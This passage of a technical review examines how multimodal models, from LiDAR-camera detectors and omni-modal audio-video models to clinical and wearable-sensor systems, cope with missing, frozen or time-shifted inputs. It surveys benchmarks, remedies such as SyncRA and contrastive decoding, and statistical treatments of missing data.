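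Frozen data give a less encouraging result. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, three fusion detectors found no objects on nuScenes when they received no LiDAR points. When half of the LiDAR frames were frozen, each repeating the previous one, their mAP was 25.3, 35.2 and 33.4. These scores are only 50% to 58% of the detectors' scores on clean data, and the other half of the frames were intact. The loss grew in proportion to the share of frozen frames. If that trend continued to 100%, the detectors would score about 4, 9 and 0, so a frozen LiDAR frame helped them little more than an empty one.

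### Which sensor's delay does more harm

For object detection, most of the evidence suggests that late LiDAR data does more harm than late camera data. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, delaying the LiDAR by one frame lowered the mAP of the detector MVXNet from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars, from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. Delaying the camera by up to five frames made almost no difference. A one-frame LiDAR delay did less damage to BEVFusion, lowering its score for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, and a one-frame camera delay lowered that score by only 7.4%.

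Finkenzeller and colleagues compared four detectors on recorded drives in city traffic, through a left turn, on a highway and in a residential area. The table gives recall averaged over the four drives.

| Detector | Type of fusion | No delay | Camera 200 ms late | LiDAR 200 ms late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirConv-L | Early | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| EPNet | Middle | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| CLOCs | Late | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
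| Frustum ConvNet | Multi-stage | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that LiDAR delays do more harm than camera delays, but only EPNet shows a large difference. CLOCs and Frustum ConvNet failed whichever sensor was late. The researchers attribute this to processing each sensor separately before fusion. A late sensor gives CLOCs mismatched candidate objects and Frustum ConvNet the wrong search region, and the fusion step no longer has the raw data to correct them.

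Late fusion often works well when a sensor is missing, but these results suggest that it can be among the worst designs when a sensor's data is delayed, if it requires the sensors' detections to match. CLOCs also lacks late fusion's usual advantage with missing inputs, since it detected nothing without the camera in tests by Gao and colleagues. The comparison includes only one detector of each type, so it can't separate the effect of fusion from other differences between the detectors.

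Late LiDAR data is so damaging partly because the LiDAR supplies the box positions. In the left-turn drive, all the other vehicles were parked and the test car moved at about 30 km/h, so it travelled about 1.7 metres in 200 ms. If a detector locates a parked car perfectly in the old sweep, its box is 1.7 metres from the car's current position relative to the sensor. For a car 4.09 metres long, that gives an overlap (IoU) of about 0.42 by the earlier formula. The test required more than 0.5, so even this perfect detection would count as a miss. A late image has less effect because it usually still shows the right kind of object in roughly the right direction, and the LiDAR supplies the distance.

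Some of the harm from late inputs comes from their age instead of misalignment. When both of BEVFusion's inputs were one frame late, they were aligned with each other, but its score for cars fell to 9.6, compared with 30.5 when only the LiDAR was late. The current image evidently helped correct the old LiDAR positions. Delaying the image to match the LiDAR would have restored the alignment but made detection worse.

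The Zoox detector is an exception, since late camera images were enough to ruin its results. One likely reason is that it arranges all its data in the camera's view, so the image affects where it places objects. CMT and BEVFusion instead combine sensor data in the coordinates of the scene around the car.

### Why tracking can differ from detection

Detection locates each object in one frame, and tracking also matches it to an object in the previous frame. A tracker can use appearance to make this match, and an image shows colour and texture that a sparse point cloud doesn't.

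*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* also tests MMF-JDT, a system that jointly detects and tracks cars. Unlike the two detectors, MMF-JDT was more sensitive to camera delays than to lidar delays. A delay of three camera frames lowered its tracking accuracy (MOTA) by 73%, and it confused the identities of cars much more often. The paper suggests that, with a late image, the tracker probably looks for a car's appearance in a part of the image that shows something else.

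Delaying both streams by the same five frames lowered MOTA by only 1.4%, whereas random delays to both lowered it by 60.5%. A constant delay keeps the frames in order and the streams aligned, so the tracker can still follow each car from one frame to the next. Random delays disrupt both. (Half a second should also displace the cars' boxes, so the small loss suggests that the scoring tolerated some displacement or used equally old positions as the correct answers.)

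However, not all trackers are this sensitive to a late camera. The two that Gao and colleagues tested lost about 60% of their accuracy with the LiDAR 0.3 seconds late and only 10% to 20% with the camera late. Both studies used KITTI, where three frames last about 0.3 seconds, so the delays were similar. The opposite results most likely come from how each tracker links objects between frames. Gao and colleagues tested delays only on tracking because they considered detection not time-sensitive, but later results for MVXNet, EPNet and the Zoox detector show that detection can be extremely sensitive to delay.

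### Where to set the cut-off

Fan and colleagues recommend using late data with a model trained on delays, and dropping the sensor once the delay exceeds a threshold. They give 150 ms as an example, but their results cover only a delay of 100 ms, so they don't show that 150 ms is the right limit.

A single lateness limit for every sensor would fit the evidence poorly. LiDAR is usually the most harmful sensor to use late without correction, but dropping it also does the most harm. So if a model can correct for delays, it makes sense to keep late LiDAR data longer than late images.

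The best limit also depends on how fast objects are moving. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, a LiDAR sweep corrected only for the car's own movement was far better than none for stationary objects at every delay up to half a second. For moving objects, CMT scored 21.1 with a sweep 0.25 seconds old and 11.9 with one 0.5 seconds old, compared with 14.7 from the cameras alone. If the score fell steadily between those delays, the sweep would become worse than none at about 0.42 seconds. The same calculation for UniBEV gives 0.46 seconds. The limit would be shorter on a highway, where objects move farther in the same time.

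Any limit on delay works only if the system can measure how late the data are. When the simulated driving system in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* received old LiDAR data with current timestamps, it failed to detect an oncoming truck and collided with it. In another run, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. A missing sweep could have triggered a fallback, such as slowing down, but these sweeps appeared to be on time. Detecting them would require checking the data itself, for example by comparing images and sweeps, as AION does.

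## Do large pretrained models avoid the problem?

Most of the models described so far learn one task from a fixed set of inputs. Large pretrained models learn from many combinations of text, images, sound and video, and this could make them robust for two reasons. First, examples without sound or without images appear throughout their training, which resembles modality dropout on a very large scale. Second, enough ordinary video might teach them which sounds belong to which moments, without timing labels.

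Pretraining alone is not enough. BLIP-2 did worse without images than a text-only model, and the success rates of vision-language-action policies fell by more than half when cameras failed. But researchers had trained those models further on complete inputs, so omni-modal models, which accept text, images, sound and video together, are a fairer test.

### One sequence for sound and video

*Omni-Vinci* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model of this kind with 9 billion parameters. It starts from a text-only language model. Encoders turn images and sound into embeddings in the same format as the language model's words, and the language model processes them all as one sequence. A silent video produces a shorter sequence, so the model needs no placeholder for the missing sound. Only 15% of the 24 million training conversations combine vision and sound.

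The simplest design joins the two streams end to end, which can put a sound thousands of positions away from the image it belongs to. OmniVinci instead uses temporal grouping. It divides the timeline into equal intervals and places the images $V_k$ and sounds $A_k$ from each interval together:

$$[V_1, A_1, V_2, A_2, \dots, V_K, A_K]$$

With two-second intervals, a bark at 3 seconds comes right after the images from between 2 and 4 seconds. This order doesn't indicate how many seconds have passed, so OmniVinci also rotates each embedding by an amount that depends on its capture time $t$. It treats the embedding's $C$ numbers as points in a series of planes and turns them by the angle

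$$\frac{2\pi t}{T_{\max}\,\theta^{\,i/C}}$$

where $i$ is the position in the embedding and $\theta$ makes later positions turn more slowly. If $T_{\max}$ is 60 seconds, the first pair of numbers turns by 90° for anything captured at 15 seconds, whether image or sound, and by 93° at 15.5 seconds.

On Daily-Omni, temporal grouping raised accuracy from 54.55% to 60.99%, and the rotation raised it to 65.66%. The gains on WorldSense were smaller, from 42.21% to 44.51% and then 45.46%. Accuracy also rose from 36.46% to 39.64% on OmniBench, which pairs sound with still images. Matching sounds to moments in a video can't explain that gain, so some of the improvement on the other benchmarks may not come from better timing either.

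### When the sound is missing

*Omni2Web* (Han, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when newer models lose an input. People recorded their screens while asking for changes to a web page, using phrases such as "move this below that" and pointing with the cursor. The model had to write out each instruction in full. The table gives separate F1 scores for identifying the right part of the page (the target) and the right change (the action).

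| Input | Gemini 3.5 Flash, targets | Gemini 3.5 Flash, actions | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, targets | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 4.9 | 31.5 | 8.5 | 48.9 |
| Silent video and transcript | 30.9 | 45.2 | 23.8 | 41.4 |
| Video with sound | 47.0 | 47.9 | 50.0 | 48.3 |

Without video, the models had little chance of working out what "this" meant, so most of that drop comes from lost information. The drop without sound is harder to explain this way, because the transcript still contains every word. Claude Opus 5 received only images and a transcript and scored 48.1 on targets, so those inputs evidently allow a much better result than Gemini or Qwen achieved. But Claude Opus 5 may be a generally stronger model, so this comparison can't separate the two causes as precisely as the unimodal gap does.

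A small drop in accuracy when an input is missing can also be misleading. *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding* (Jeong, Kim and Ro, 2026) uses a benchmark called DAVE, in which each clip shows four actions and has an added sound. The model must identify which action is visible when that sound plays. OmniVinci answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the sound and 41.6% without it, while video-SALMONN 2+ answered 42.5% correctly with it and 40.8% without it.

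Both models hardly used the sound even when they had it. Nobody can know the answer without the sound, so a model that relied on it would do much worse once it was removed, yet both models had only a small missing-modality gap. Judged by that gap alone, they would seem very robust. They may have beaten the 20% expected from guessing among five options by favouring long actions. The correct action was the longest of the four in 52.5% of the questions, and without sound both models chose the longest about 39% of the time.

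### Two ways to fail on timing

When the sound is late, a model that relies on timing makes mistakes because it matches words to the wrong pictures. Ignoring timing avoids these mistakes and makes a model look robust on ordinary questions, such as which animal is barking, but the model then can't answer questions that depend on when things happened.

In Omni2Web, the meaning of "this" depends on where the cursor was when the speaker said it. Han and colleagues shifted the sound of 300 recordings by five seconds, half of them forwards and half backwards, and moved the part that ran off one end to the other so that no speech was lost. The average of the target and action scores fell from 47.65 to 35.99 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 48.39 to 34.66 for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Target scores fell by 18.3 points for Gemini and 20.8 for Qwen, while action scores fell by 5.0 and 6.7.

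Both models were therefore using the timing, and the shift caused errors. With the sound shifted by five seconds, their scores were close to those they got on the full benchmark with a silent video and a transcript that didn't show when each word was spoken (38.1 and 32.6).

Other models seem to ignore timing. *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (2026) reports that models can recognise an event in the picture and predict its likely sound without checking that the sound is present or synchronised. A test for this has to change the timing in a way that changes the correct answer.

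### Swapping sounds and scenes

*SyncRA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 videos for such a test. Each video has four short windows, each with a different scene and spoken phrase, and the question is which scene is visible while a given phrase is spoken. The test also includes three altered versions of each video, with the sound, the pictures, or both swapped between windows. Swapping only the sound or only the pictures changes the correct answer, while swapping both keeps each phrase with its original scene but moves the pair to another time.

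A model that only learns which scene suits a phrase will do well on the originals and when both streams are exchanged, but badly when only one is. Qwen3-Omni roughly fit this pattern, scoring 76.5% on the originals and 71.0% with both streams exchanged, but 47.3% with only the sound exchanged and 30.8% with only the pictures exchanged.

The main score counts a phrase only if the model is right in all four versions, which random guessing would achieve 0.4% of the time. The table compares the released models with copies trained further on about 10,000 questions from other videos. Some copies were trained on the answers alone, and others were also trained with the SyncRA method.

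| Model | Parameters | As released | Trained on answers | Trained with SyncRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7 billion | 2.25% | 11.00% | 20.75% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 9 billion | 35.50% | 57.25% | 62.25% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 30 billion | 13.25% | 34.00% | 62.50% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 30 billion | 0.50% | 6.00% | 16.50% |

Training on answers helped every model but did not solve the problem. When the pictures were swapped, Qwen3-Omni still chose the phrase's original scene 33% of the time. Its score rose only to 35.00% with four times as many training steps, and to 36.75% with three times as much data.

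The model already contained information about time. A linear readout could estimate when a sound occurred with an average error of 9.0 seconds, and when an image occurred with an average error of 5.7 seconds, compared with about 31 seconds for readouts trained on shuffled times. But the features of a sound and an image from the same moment were not especially similar. When Xu and colleagues searched for the closest match across the two streams, they found the right interval only 13.4% of the time. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) describes a similar pattern for content. Sound understanding fell by up to 56% when sound and picture conflicted, even though the intermediate layers still contained information about the sound.

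SyncRA trains the model to make sound and image features from the same moment similar. It takes the features from one intermediate layer and averages each type within each interval. An extra layer, removed after training, reduces both averages to 64 numbers. SyncRA then adds CLIP's contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the usual loss on the answers, but compares moments of one video instead of separate images and captions. Since all the candidates come from the same video, recognising its general subject doesn't help the model match them. The timestamps in the input supply the correct pairs, so nobody has to label them. In Qwen3-Omni, the method raised the share of correct matches from 13.4% to 96.9%.

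A control experiment shows that ordinary questions measure this ability poorly. Xu and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-Omni on deliberately wrong pairs of moments. It scored 78.8% on Daily-Omni, close to SyncRA's 79.0% and above the 75.9% from training on answers alone. On the exchange test, however, it scored 31.0%, about half of SyncRA's 62.5%.

SyncRA's result also depends on the multiple-choice format. When Qwen3-Omni had to describe the scene in its own words, it scored 33.8% with SyncRA and 13.0% with training on answers alone.

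### Moving the soundtrack

Jeong and colleagues found the same insensitivity in OmniVinci, even though the model receives the timing of every sound and image through temporal grouping and rotation. They moved the whole soundtrack of DAVE clips earlier or later by 4, 8 or 16 seconds and kept the cases where the added sound now coincided with a different action. The table shows how often the model chose the original action and the newly correct one, with and without their proposed fix.

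| Shift | Original action | New action | Original action, with remedy | New action, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 35.7% | 22.7% | 37.0% | 25.7% |
| 8 s | 38.0% | 25.0% | 37.7% | 29.6% |
| 16 s | 34.3% | 29.4% | 26.9% | 35.6% |

The ordinary model preferred the outdated answer at every shift. Some of that preference may come from a bias towards long actions, because moving the sound doesn't change how long each action lasts.

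The remedy, modality-shift contrastive decoding, needs no training. The model scores each possible answer four times: with the original input ($z$), with the sound features rearranged in time ($z_A$), with the video features rearranged ($z_V$), and with both rearranged in the same way ($z_{AV}$). The rearrangement swaps the two halves of each 30-second window. The final score is

$$\tilde{z} = z + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(z - z_A - z_V + z_{AV})$$

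where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose one answer scores 2.5 in all four conditions, because the model bases it on the pictures alone. The bracket is zero, so its score stays at 2.5. Another answer scores 2.0 originally, 1.0 and 1.2 when one stream moves, and 1.8 when both move together. Its bracket is 1.6, and with $\alpha = 5$, the value used for OmniVinci, its score rises to 6.0. The correction therefore favours answers that depend on sound and picture being aligned.

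On the unaltered DAVE questions, accuracy rose by 5.5 points for OmniVinci and 3.0 for video-SALMONN 2+, but the models took 1.9 and 2.4 times as long to answer. Jeong and colleagues chose $\alpha$ using the same benchmarks they report results on, so the gains may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. In the shift test, almost all the benefit came from clips whose sound had been moved earlier. The share of newly correct answers rose from 24.8% to 34.8% when the sound was 16 seconds early, but stayed at 36.9% when it was 16 seconds late.

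### Does size help?

*AVTRACE* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on seven tasks involving time. The tasks include finding when a sound starts, listing the steps of a procedure in order, and judging whether sound and picture are synchronised.

On synchrony, all five models scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, below the 55.6% that a program would score by always answering "no". The largest, Qwen3-Omni, scored 43.5%. It was much better than the others at finding when a sound starts, with 42.6% of its answers within a second of the reference, compared with 5.3% to 27.3%. That comparison favours Qwen3-Omni because it helped produce the reference answers and because two of the smaller models received only the first 30 seconds of each clip.

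Training on the tasks mattered more than model size. A small Gemma 4 model improved from 27.3% to as much as 45.0% on sound onsets, overtaking Qwen3-Omni, and from 46.9% to 57.6% on synchrony. But in a separate set of clips, the trained model judged synchrony better with one image every eight seconds (61.6%) than with two a second (57.6%). Images eight seconds apart can't reveal a half-second offset, so the model was probably relying on clues other than the timing of the two streams. In some of the clips, for example, the sound had been replaced rather than moved.

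The larger models didn't do better on the exchange test either. MiniCPM-o 4.5, with 9 billion parameters, did far better as released than either model with 30 billion, although those two use only about 3 billion for each token. Its features were also better aligned from the start. A small trained readout matched sounds and images from the same second 78.6% of the time, compared with at most 28.3% for the other three models. None of these tests compares different sizes of one model trained in the same way, so they can't rule out a benefit from scale, but they show that a larger model isn't necessarily better at timing.

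The balance of the training data may matter more. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) argues that models favour images partly because image encoders are trained on much larger datasets, and with stronger supervision, than sound encoders are.

### Trusting the timestamps

Some of the newest models in these tests improved when they received the timing as text. Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 one image per second and a transcript, then added the start and end time of each spoken instruction. The average score rose from 48.89 to 57.65 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 40.47 to 55.45 for Grok 4.6. Both results are well above those of Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which received the original sound from the same recordings. But people wrote the transcripts and separate software found the times, so much of the synchronisation took place outside the model.

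Training a model to follow timestamps helps only if the timestamps are right. When Xu and colleagues delayed the sound by two intervals, the SyncRA version of Qwen3-Omni matched sounds with the images that now coincided with them 96.45% of the time, and with their original images only 0.01% of the time. This is correct when someone has edited the video and asks about the edited version. If a slow network caused the delay, the same behaviour attaches the speaker's words to the wrong scene.

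A model that ignores timing would sometimes handle misaligned inputs correctly by matching on content. Correcting the model to use timing therefore makes it more vulnerable to such inputs, unless something else detects the misalignment. SyncRA does not try to detect it, and the synchrony scores in AVTRACE suggest that current open models can't. A separate check such as SyncNet, or reliable capture times from the recording system, would still be necessary.

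## Do the tests resemble failures in use?

Most tests of missing inputs start from a complete dataset. A program deletes one modality from a fixed share of the examples, chosen at random, and usually identifies the missing modality to the model. This makes methods easy to compare, because every model can be tested on the same gaps. But it leaves out much of what makes real faults difficult. For example, a system in use may have to detect the fault itself, and other sensors may fail at the same time.

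### Two benchmarks

*MULTIBENCH* (Liang, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) is an early standard set of such tests. It covers 15 datasets, including videos of people expressing opinions, data from robot arms, and share prices. Some tests damage one modality with errors typical of it, such as spelling mistakes in text. Others remove a whole modality, or a stretch of time from a recording.

*MULTIBENCH* measures robustness in two ways. Relative robustness is accuracy on the damaged data. Effective robustness is how slowly accuracy falls, adjusted for each model's accuracy on clean data. A model that falls from 90% to 80% has higher relative robustness but lower effective robustness than one that falls from 75% to 72%. In the benchmark's tests, the more accurate methods tended to have higher relative robustness and lower effective robustness, and very few did well on both.

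*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) is a current version of the test, covering six models and nine sets of medical and wearable-sensor data. It removes either whole channels, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG), or separate stretches of time within each channel, at rates of 20% and 50%. Each example comes with availability masks, and the gaps follow the same distribution in training and testing.

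The models' rankings depended on how data were missing. On Challenge-2012, a set of intensive-care records, FuseMoE had the highest AUROC of the six models (0.793) when half of each channel's readings were missing, but the second lowest (0.616) when half of the channels were missing. Some runs on this dataset were unstable, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

Models also look more robust when the same kind of input is missing in training and testing. In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained three models on complete ECGs from one collection, fitted a new output layer to complete ECGs from another, and removed leads only in the final test. With half the leads missing, AUROC fell by 0.033, 0.014 and 0.070. When the same three designs were trained on the second collection with leads missing, the drops were 0.014, 0.006 and 0.046. Part of the difference may come from switching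 collections.

### Gaps in intensive care

Real gaps often affect several sensors at once. Poette, Mouysset and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking imputation strategies for missing time-series data in critical care*, examined hourly heart rate, breathing rate, blood oxygen and blood pressure from 26,167 intensive-care stays. Each variable was missing between 2.7% and 5.0% of the time. About 16% of the gaps affected all four together, which could happen when staff disconnect a patient for a scan or procedure. If the gaps in each variable had been independent, all four would have been missing together in about two hours per million.

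Most gaps were short. In 53% of cases, one variable was missing for one hour. But the researchers excluded stays with more than 16 missing hours out of 48, so the longest interruptions are under-represented.

Some faults leave no gap in the data, such as frozen frames, wrong timestamps and the one-frame lags in the Zoox vehicle log. A benchmark that supplies a perfect availability mask can't measure how well a system copes with them.

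### When a gap carries information

Statisticians distinguish three reasons for missing data. In *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series with simulated spatio-temporal missingness*, Giesa, Zhumagambetov and colleagues (2026) attribute this distinction to Rubin. Let $m$ be the availability mask, and let $x_{\text{obs}}$ and $x_{\text{mis}}$ be the observed and missing parts of the complete data.

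- Data are *missing completely at random* if $P(m \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P(m)$. A thermometer that fails unpredictably is an example.
- They are *missing at random* if $P(m \mid x_{\text{obs}}, x_{\text{mis}}) = P(m \mid x_{\text{obs}})$, so that the recorded data account for any pattern in the gaps. Blood oxygen is hard to measure in very cold patients, but the patient's temperature may be on record.
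- They are *missing not at random* if the gaps still depend on something unrecorded after the recorded data are taken into account.

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a hospital and 100 of them have a disease. Doctors order a scan for 90% of the patients who look ill and 10% of those who look well.

| Patients | Total | With the disease | Not scanned | Not scanned, with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
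| Look ill | 200 | 80 | 20 | 8 |
| Look well | 800 | 20 | 720 | 18 |

If the model's inputs don't include how a patient looked, the scans are missing not at random. Of the 740 patients without a scan, 26 have the disease, so the best prediction for each of them is a 3.5% chance of disease. A model that learned from randomly deleted scans would predict 10%, the rate among all patients and almost three times the correct figure.

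If the patient's appearance is recorded and the model can use it, the same scans are missing at random. The best predictions without a scan are then 40% for patients who look ill and 2.5% for those who look well, and a model trained with random deletion learns both correctly.

Even then, a test with random deletion gives the wrong average error. In the test, one in five patients without a scan looks ill, compared with one in 37 in the hospital. The average squared error of the best predictions is higher in the test (0.068) than in the hospital (0.030), because the patients who go without scans in the hospital are easier to predict.

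### Records with natural gaps

Medical data are rarely missing completely at random, according to *Comparison of Imputation Strategies for Incomplete Electronic Health Data* (2026). For example, very ill patients may be unable to undergo some tests, so a missing result can indicate either severe illness or good health.

Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, measured how closely missing inputs were related to outcomes in 20,000 patients from the hospital database MIMIC-IV. The possible inputs were structured records, chest X-rays, radiology reports and discharge summaries, and 35% of the patients had no usable discharge summary. Among patients with all four inputs, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days and 7.1% were later admitted to intensive care, compared with 13.3% and 3.2% of the others.

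Their model uses the pattern of available inputs to set how much weight each input gets when it combines them. After training, the researchers also calculate the model's average error for each pattern on held-out patients and, if the error is large enough, add it to later predictions for that pattern. For instance, if patients with no X-ray returned to hospital 3 percentage points more often than predicted, the model's predictions for such patients would rise by 3 points.

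The model outperformed all 13 other methods. Its AUROC for predicting a return to hospital was 0.773 on MIMIC-IV, compared with 0.741 for the next-best method, and 0.819 on a second database, eICU, compared with 0.801. The model also reconstructs hidden inputs and uses a separately trained predictor for each modality, so these gains don't all come from the pattern.

Similarly, *When Pattern-by-Pattern Works* found that on real incomplete tables, giving the final predictor a mask significantly changed its performance, but giving the mask only to the step that fills in missing values made almost no difference.

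A model that learns from doctors' ordering habits relies on those habits staying the same. If the hospital in the example began scanning every patient it could, a missing scan would no longer suggest good health, and the prediction of 3.5% would be wrong.

### Whether rankings survive

Giesa and colleagues tested whether realistic gaps change which method of filling them works best. They used five vital signs from three hospital datasets. At any time step, each sign is either present or missing, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns. They calculated how often one pattern follows another in the original records. These probabilities define a Markov chain, in which the next pattern depends only on the current one, and they used it to create gaps in complete stretches of data.

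Linear interpolation fills a gap with a straight line between the readings on either side. A neural network that processes the series in both directions had average errors 29% to 66% lower than interpolation when the gaps were completely random. With the realistic gaps, the network's typical error was 2% to 5% higher than interpolation's across the three datasets, and interpolation did better on each one.

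In the MIMIC data, the error on systolic blood pressure was 0.6% with random gaps and 9.9% with realistic ones. The likely reason is that systolic and diastolic pressure come from the same measurement, and in the real records they always disappeared together. Random deletion often removes only one, and a network can estimate it from the other.

The choice of method for filling in missing data mattered less when the filled-in data were used to predict death or delirium. AUROC was similar for all the methods tested, although on MIMIC a measure that focuses on the rarer outcome was 0.274 with interpolation and 0.140 with the network.

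Poette and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained their networks on random gaps and tested them on random gaps, on interruptions of one to three hours in all four variables, and on four-hour failures of one sensor. For blood pressure, the best network, SAITS, had an average error of 6.64 mmHg with random gaps and 6.97 mmHg with four-hour failures, compared with 7.26 and 7.90 mmHg for interpolation. SAITS was thus more accurate in both tests, by a slightly larger margin with four-hour failures. For four-hour failures of the oxygen sensor, however, interpolation was better.

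Both studies had to create gaps where the true values were known. *Missing data imputation techniques for wireless continuous vital signs monitoring* (2023) warns that such gaps may under-represent the situations in which data really go missing. Requiring known values can also exclude many patients. In the MIMIC data, only 14,286 of the 34,472 patients had stretches complete enough for Giesa and colleagues to use.

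The evidence on fusion methods is less direct. Rheude, Eils and Wild (2025), in *Fusion or Confusion?*, rebuilt 19 methods and compared them under the same conditions on nine datasets. One of these, UK Biobank, has 488,131 participants with up to 23 kinds of data each, and some of the data are naturally missing. The baseline was a simple model with one encoder per modality and a transformer that ignores missing modalities.

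No method reliably beat the simple model. Across the datasets, the strongest alternative had about a 30% chance of outperforming it by more than 1%. Three methods designed for missing modalities also did about as well as the simple model when the researchers deleted laboratory results, X-rays or ECGs from another hospital dataset.

Some published advantages may come from how the methods were tested. The public code for IMDer, one of those three methods, comes with instructions to start from a model trained on the complete data, so the model has already learned from the inputs that are treated as missing in the test. Rheude and colleagues also re-examined AUG, a method for balancing modalities. Its published test had the same people in the training and test data. With different people in each, the simple model matched or beat AUG.

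The comparison is biased toward the simple model, because the researchers started tuning every method from settings that suited it. However, their conclusions didn't change when they tuned one method independently. Their overall result also combines UK Biobank with datasets that have few or no natural gaps, so it doesn't show how rankings change between natural and artificial gaps. Zheng and colleagues list a comparison of the two at matched rates as future work.

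### Finding an offset by compression

Timing tests have a similar weakness. They usually assume that a recorded dataset is perfectly aligned and then delay one stream. Buschjäger and colleagues devised a way to check that assumption without labels or a trained classifier.

Their method relies on the principle of minimum description length, which prefers the model that describes the data in the fewest bits, counting both the model itself and whatever it fails to explain. If two groups of sensors record the same events, data from one group helps to describe data from the other. For example, if an ankle sensor and a chest sensor both register each step, the chest signal predicts much of the ankle signal, but only if the two are correctly aligned.

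The method first summarises all the other sensors as a single number at each time step, their first principal component. It then shifts the group under test by $\tau$ samples and reconstructs it from that summary with a straight-line formula. It counts the bits needed for the summary, the formula and the remaining errors, and compares the total with the bits needed to describe the group by itself:

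$$R(\tau) = \ell_{\text{separate}}(\tau) - \ell_{\text{shared}}(\tau), \qquad Q(\tau) = \max_{\tau'} R(\tau') - R(\tau)$$

$R$ is the saving at a given shift, and $Q$ is how far that saving falls short of the best one. If the other sensors save 300 kilobits with no shift and 400 with a shift of six samples, the best saving at any shift, then $Q(0)$ is 100 kilobits and a shift of six fits the data best.

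The reconstruction is deliberately weak, because a powerful model could rebuild the group despite the shift. The summary also stays the same at every shift and never includes the group under test, so it can't adapt to the shift. The formula allows only non-negative weights, because a negative weight would make a wave shifted by half a period look perfectly aligned.

### Two artificial tasks

Buschjäger and colleagues first tried the method on two artificial tasks with two channels each. In the first task, each channel contains the same wave plus its own constant offset. The label depends on whether the average sum of the channels exceeds 1, so a classifier needs both. In the second task, the label depends only on the frequency of the first channel.

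Four classifiers were trained on aligned data: a convolutional network (CNN), a deeper one (ResNet), a late-fusion network, and a magnitude CNN that receives only the strength of each frequency in each channel. On the first task, the first three were 100% accurate with aligned data. When the second channel was shifted, their accuracy fell to just above 70%, about what they would get by always choosing the more common label. The magnitude CNN scored 60% to 70%. On the second task, all four stayed at 100% at every shift.

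The description lengths matched these results. On the first task, the extra description length grew with the shift, then dropped after roughly one full period of the wave, when the channels lined up again. On the second, it stayed close to zero. The method therefore distinguished a task that needs alignment from one that doesn't, without using the labels.

### Nine real datasets

The researchers then applied the method and the same four classifiers to nine real datasets, including data on human activities, physiological signals and mental workload. In the next table, the preferred shift is the one that gives the shortest description of the original data. It is listed for the sensor group most sensitive to shifts by this measure. The accuracies are averages over the four classifiers from a separate test, which delayed the group whose delay harmed the classifiers most. The two groups are not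 always the same.

| Dataset | Preferred shift, samples | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, delayed | Accuracy, delayed and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordChallenge | 6 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Opportunity | 15 | 81.6% | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| PAMAP2 | 20 | 74.0% | 72.6% | 72.8% |
| UCIActivity | 56 | 92.4% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| Skoda | 0 | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| CrowdSourced | 0 | 67.1% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
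| DREAMERA | 0 | 48.3% | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| DREAMERV | 0 | 57.7% | 55.3% | 57.2% |
| STEW | 0 | 73.8% | 71.2% | 73.8% |

The average losses in accuracy from delay were small, at most 2.6 percentage points, but the classifiers differed widely. On STEW, the CNN's accuracy fell from nearly 75% to below 67% at some delays. On UCIActivity, even short delays sharply reduced the accuracy of the CNN and ResNet, while that of the other two classifiers hardly changed.

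Correction restored all the lost accuracy on Skoda, DREAMERA and STEW, but almost none on PAMAP2 and UCIActivity. SyncNet, trained on the original data, fully restored accuracy on those two. However, SyncNet uses its training data as the reference for correct alignment, so it can't detect an offset already in that data.

For the four datasets with a nonzero preferred shift, the shift was also nonzero in each of the five overlapping parts of the data used for training. But accuracy seldom improved when the researchers corrected the shifts and retrained the classifiers. The only notable gain was about one percentage point, for the ResNet on Opportunity.

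They offer several explanations. A classifier trained and tested on data with the same offset can learn to work with it. Shifting a recording after cutting it into short windows also loses the samples at the edges and can change which moment a label refers to.

Some of the offsets may not be real. The preferred shift in UCIActivity is nearly half the length of a window, and movements such as walking repeat, so the method may have matched one stride with the next. In PAMAP2, 20 samples was the largest shift tested, and a version of the method that used the labels typically preferred a shift of 3 for the same sensors. The results are good reasons to inspect how these datasets were recorded, but they don't prove that the recordings were out of sync.

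### What a flat curve can mean

If accuracy stays the same as the delay grows, the model may have learned to handle delays. Alternatively, the task may not need alignment, as in the second artificial task, where even a classifier with no protection against delay scores 100%. The training data may also have been misaligned, so that the model never learned to use the relative timing of its inputs and changing that timing doesn't lower its accuracy.

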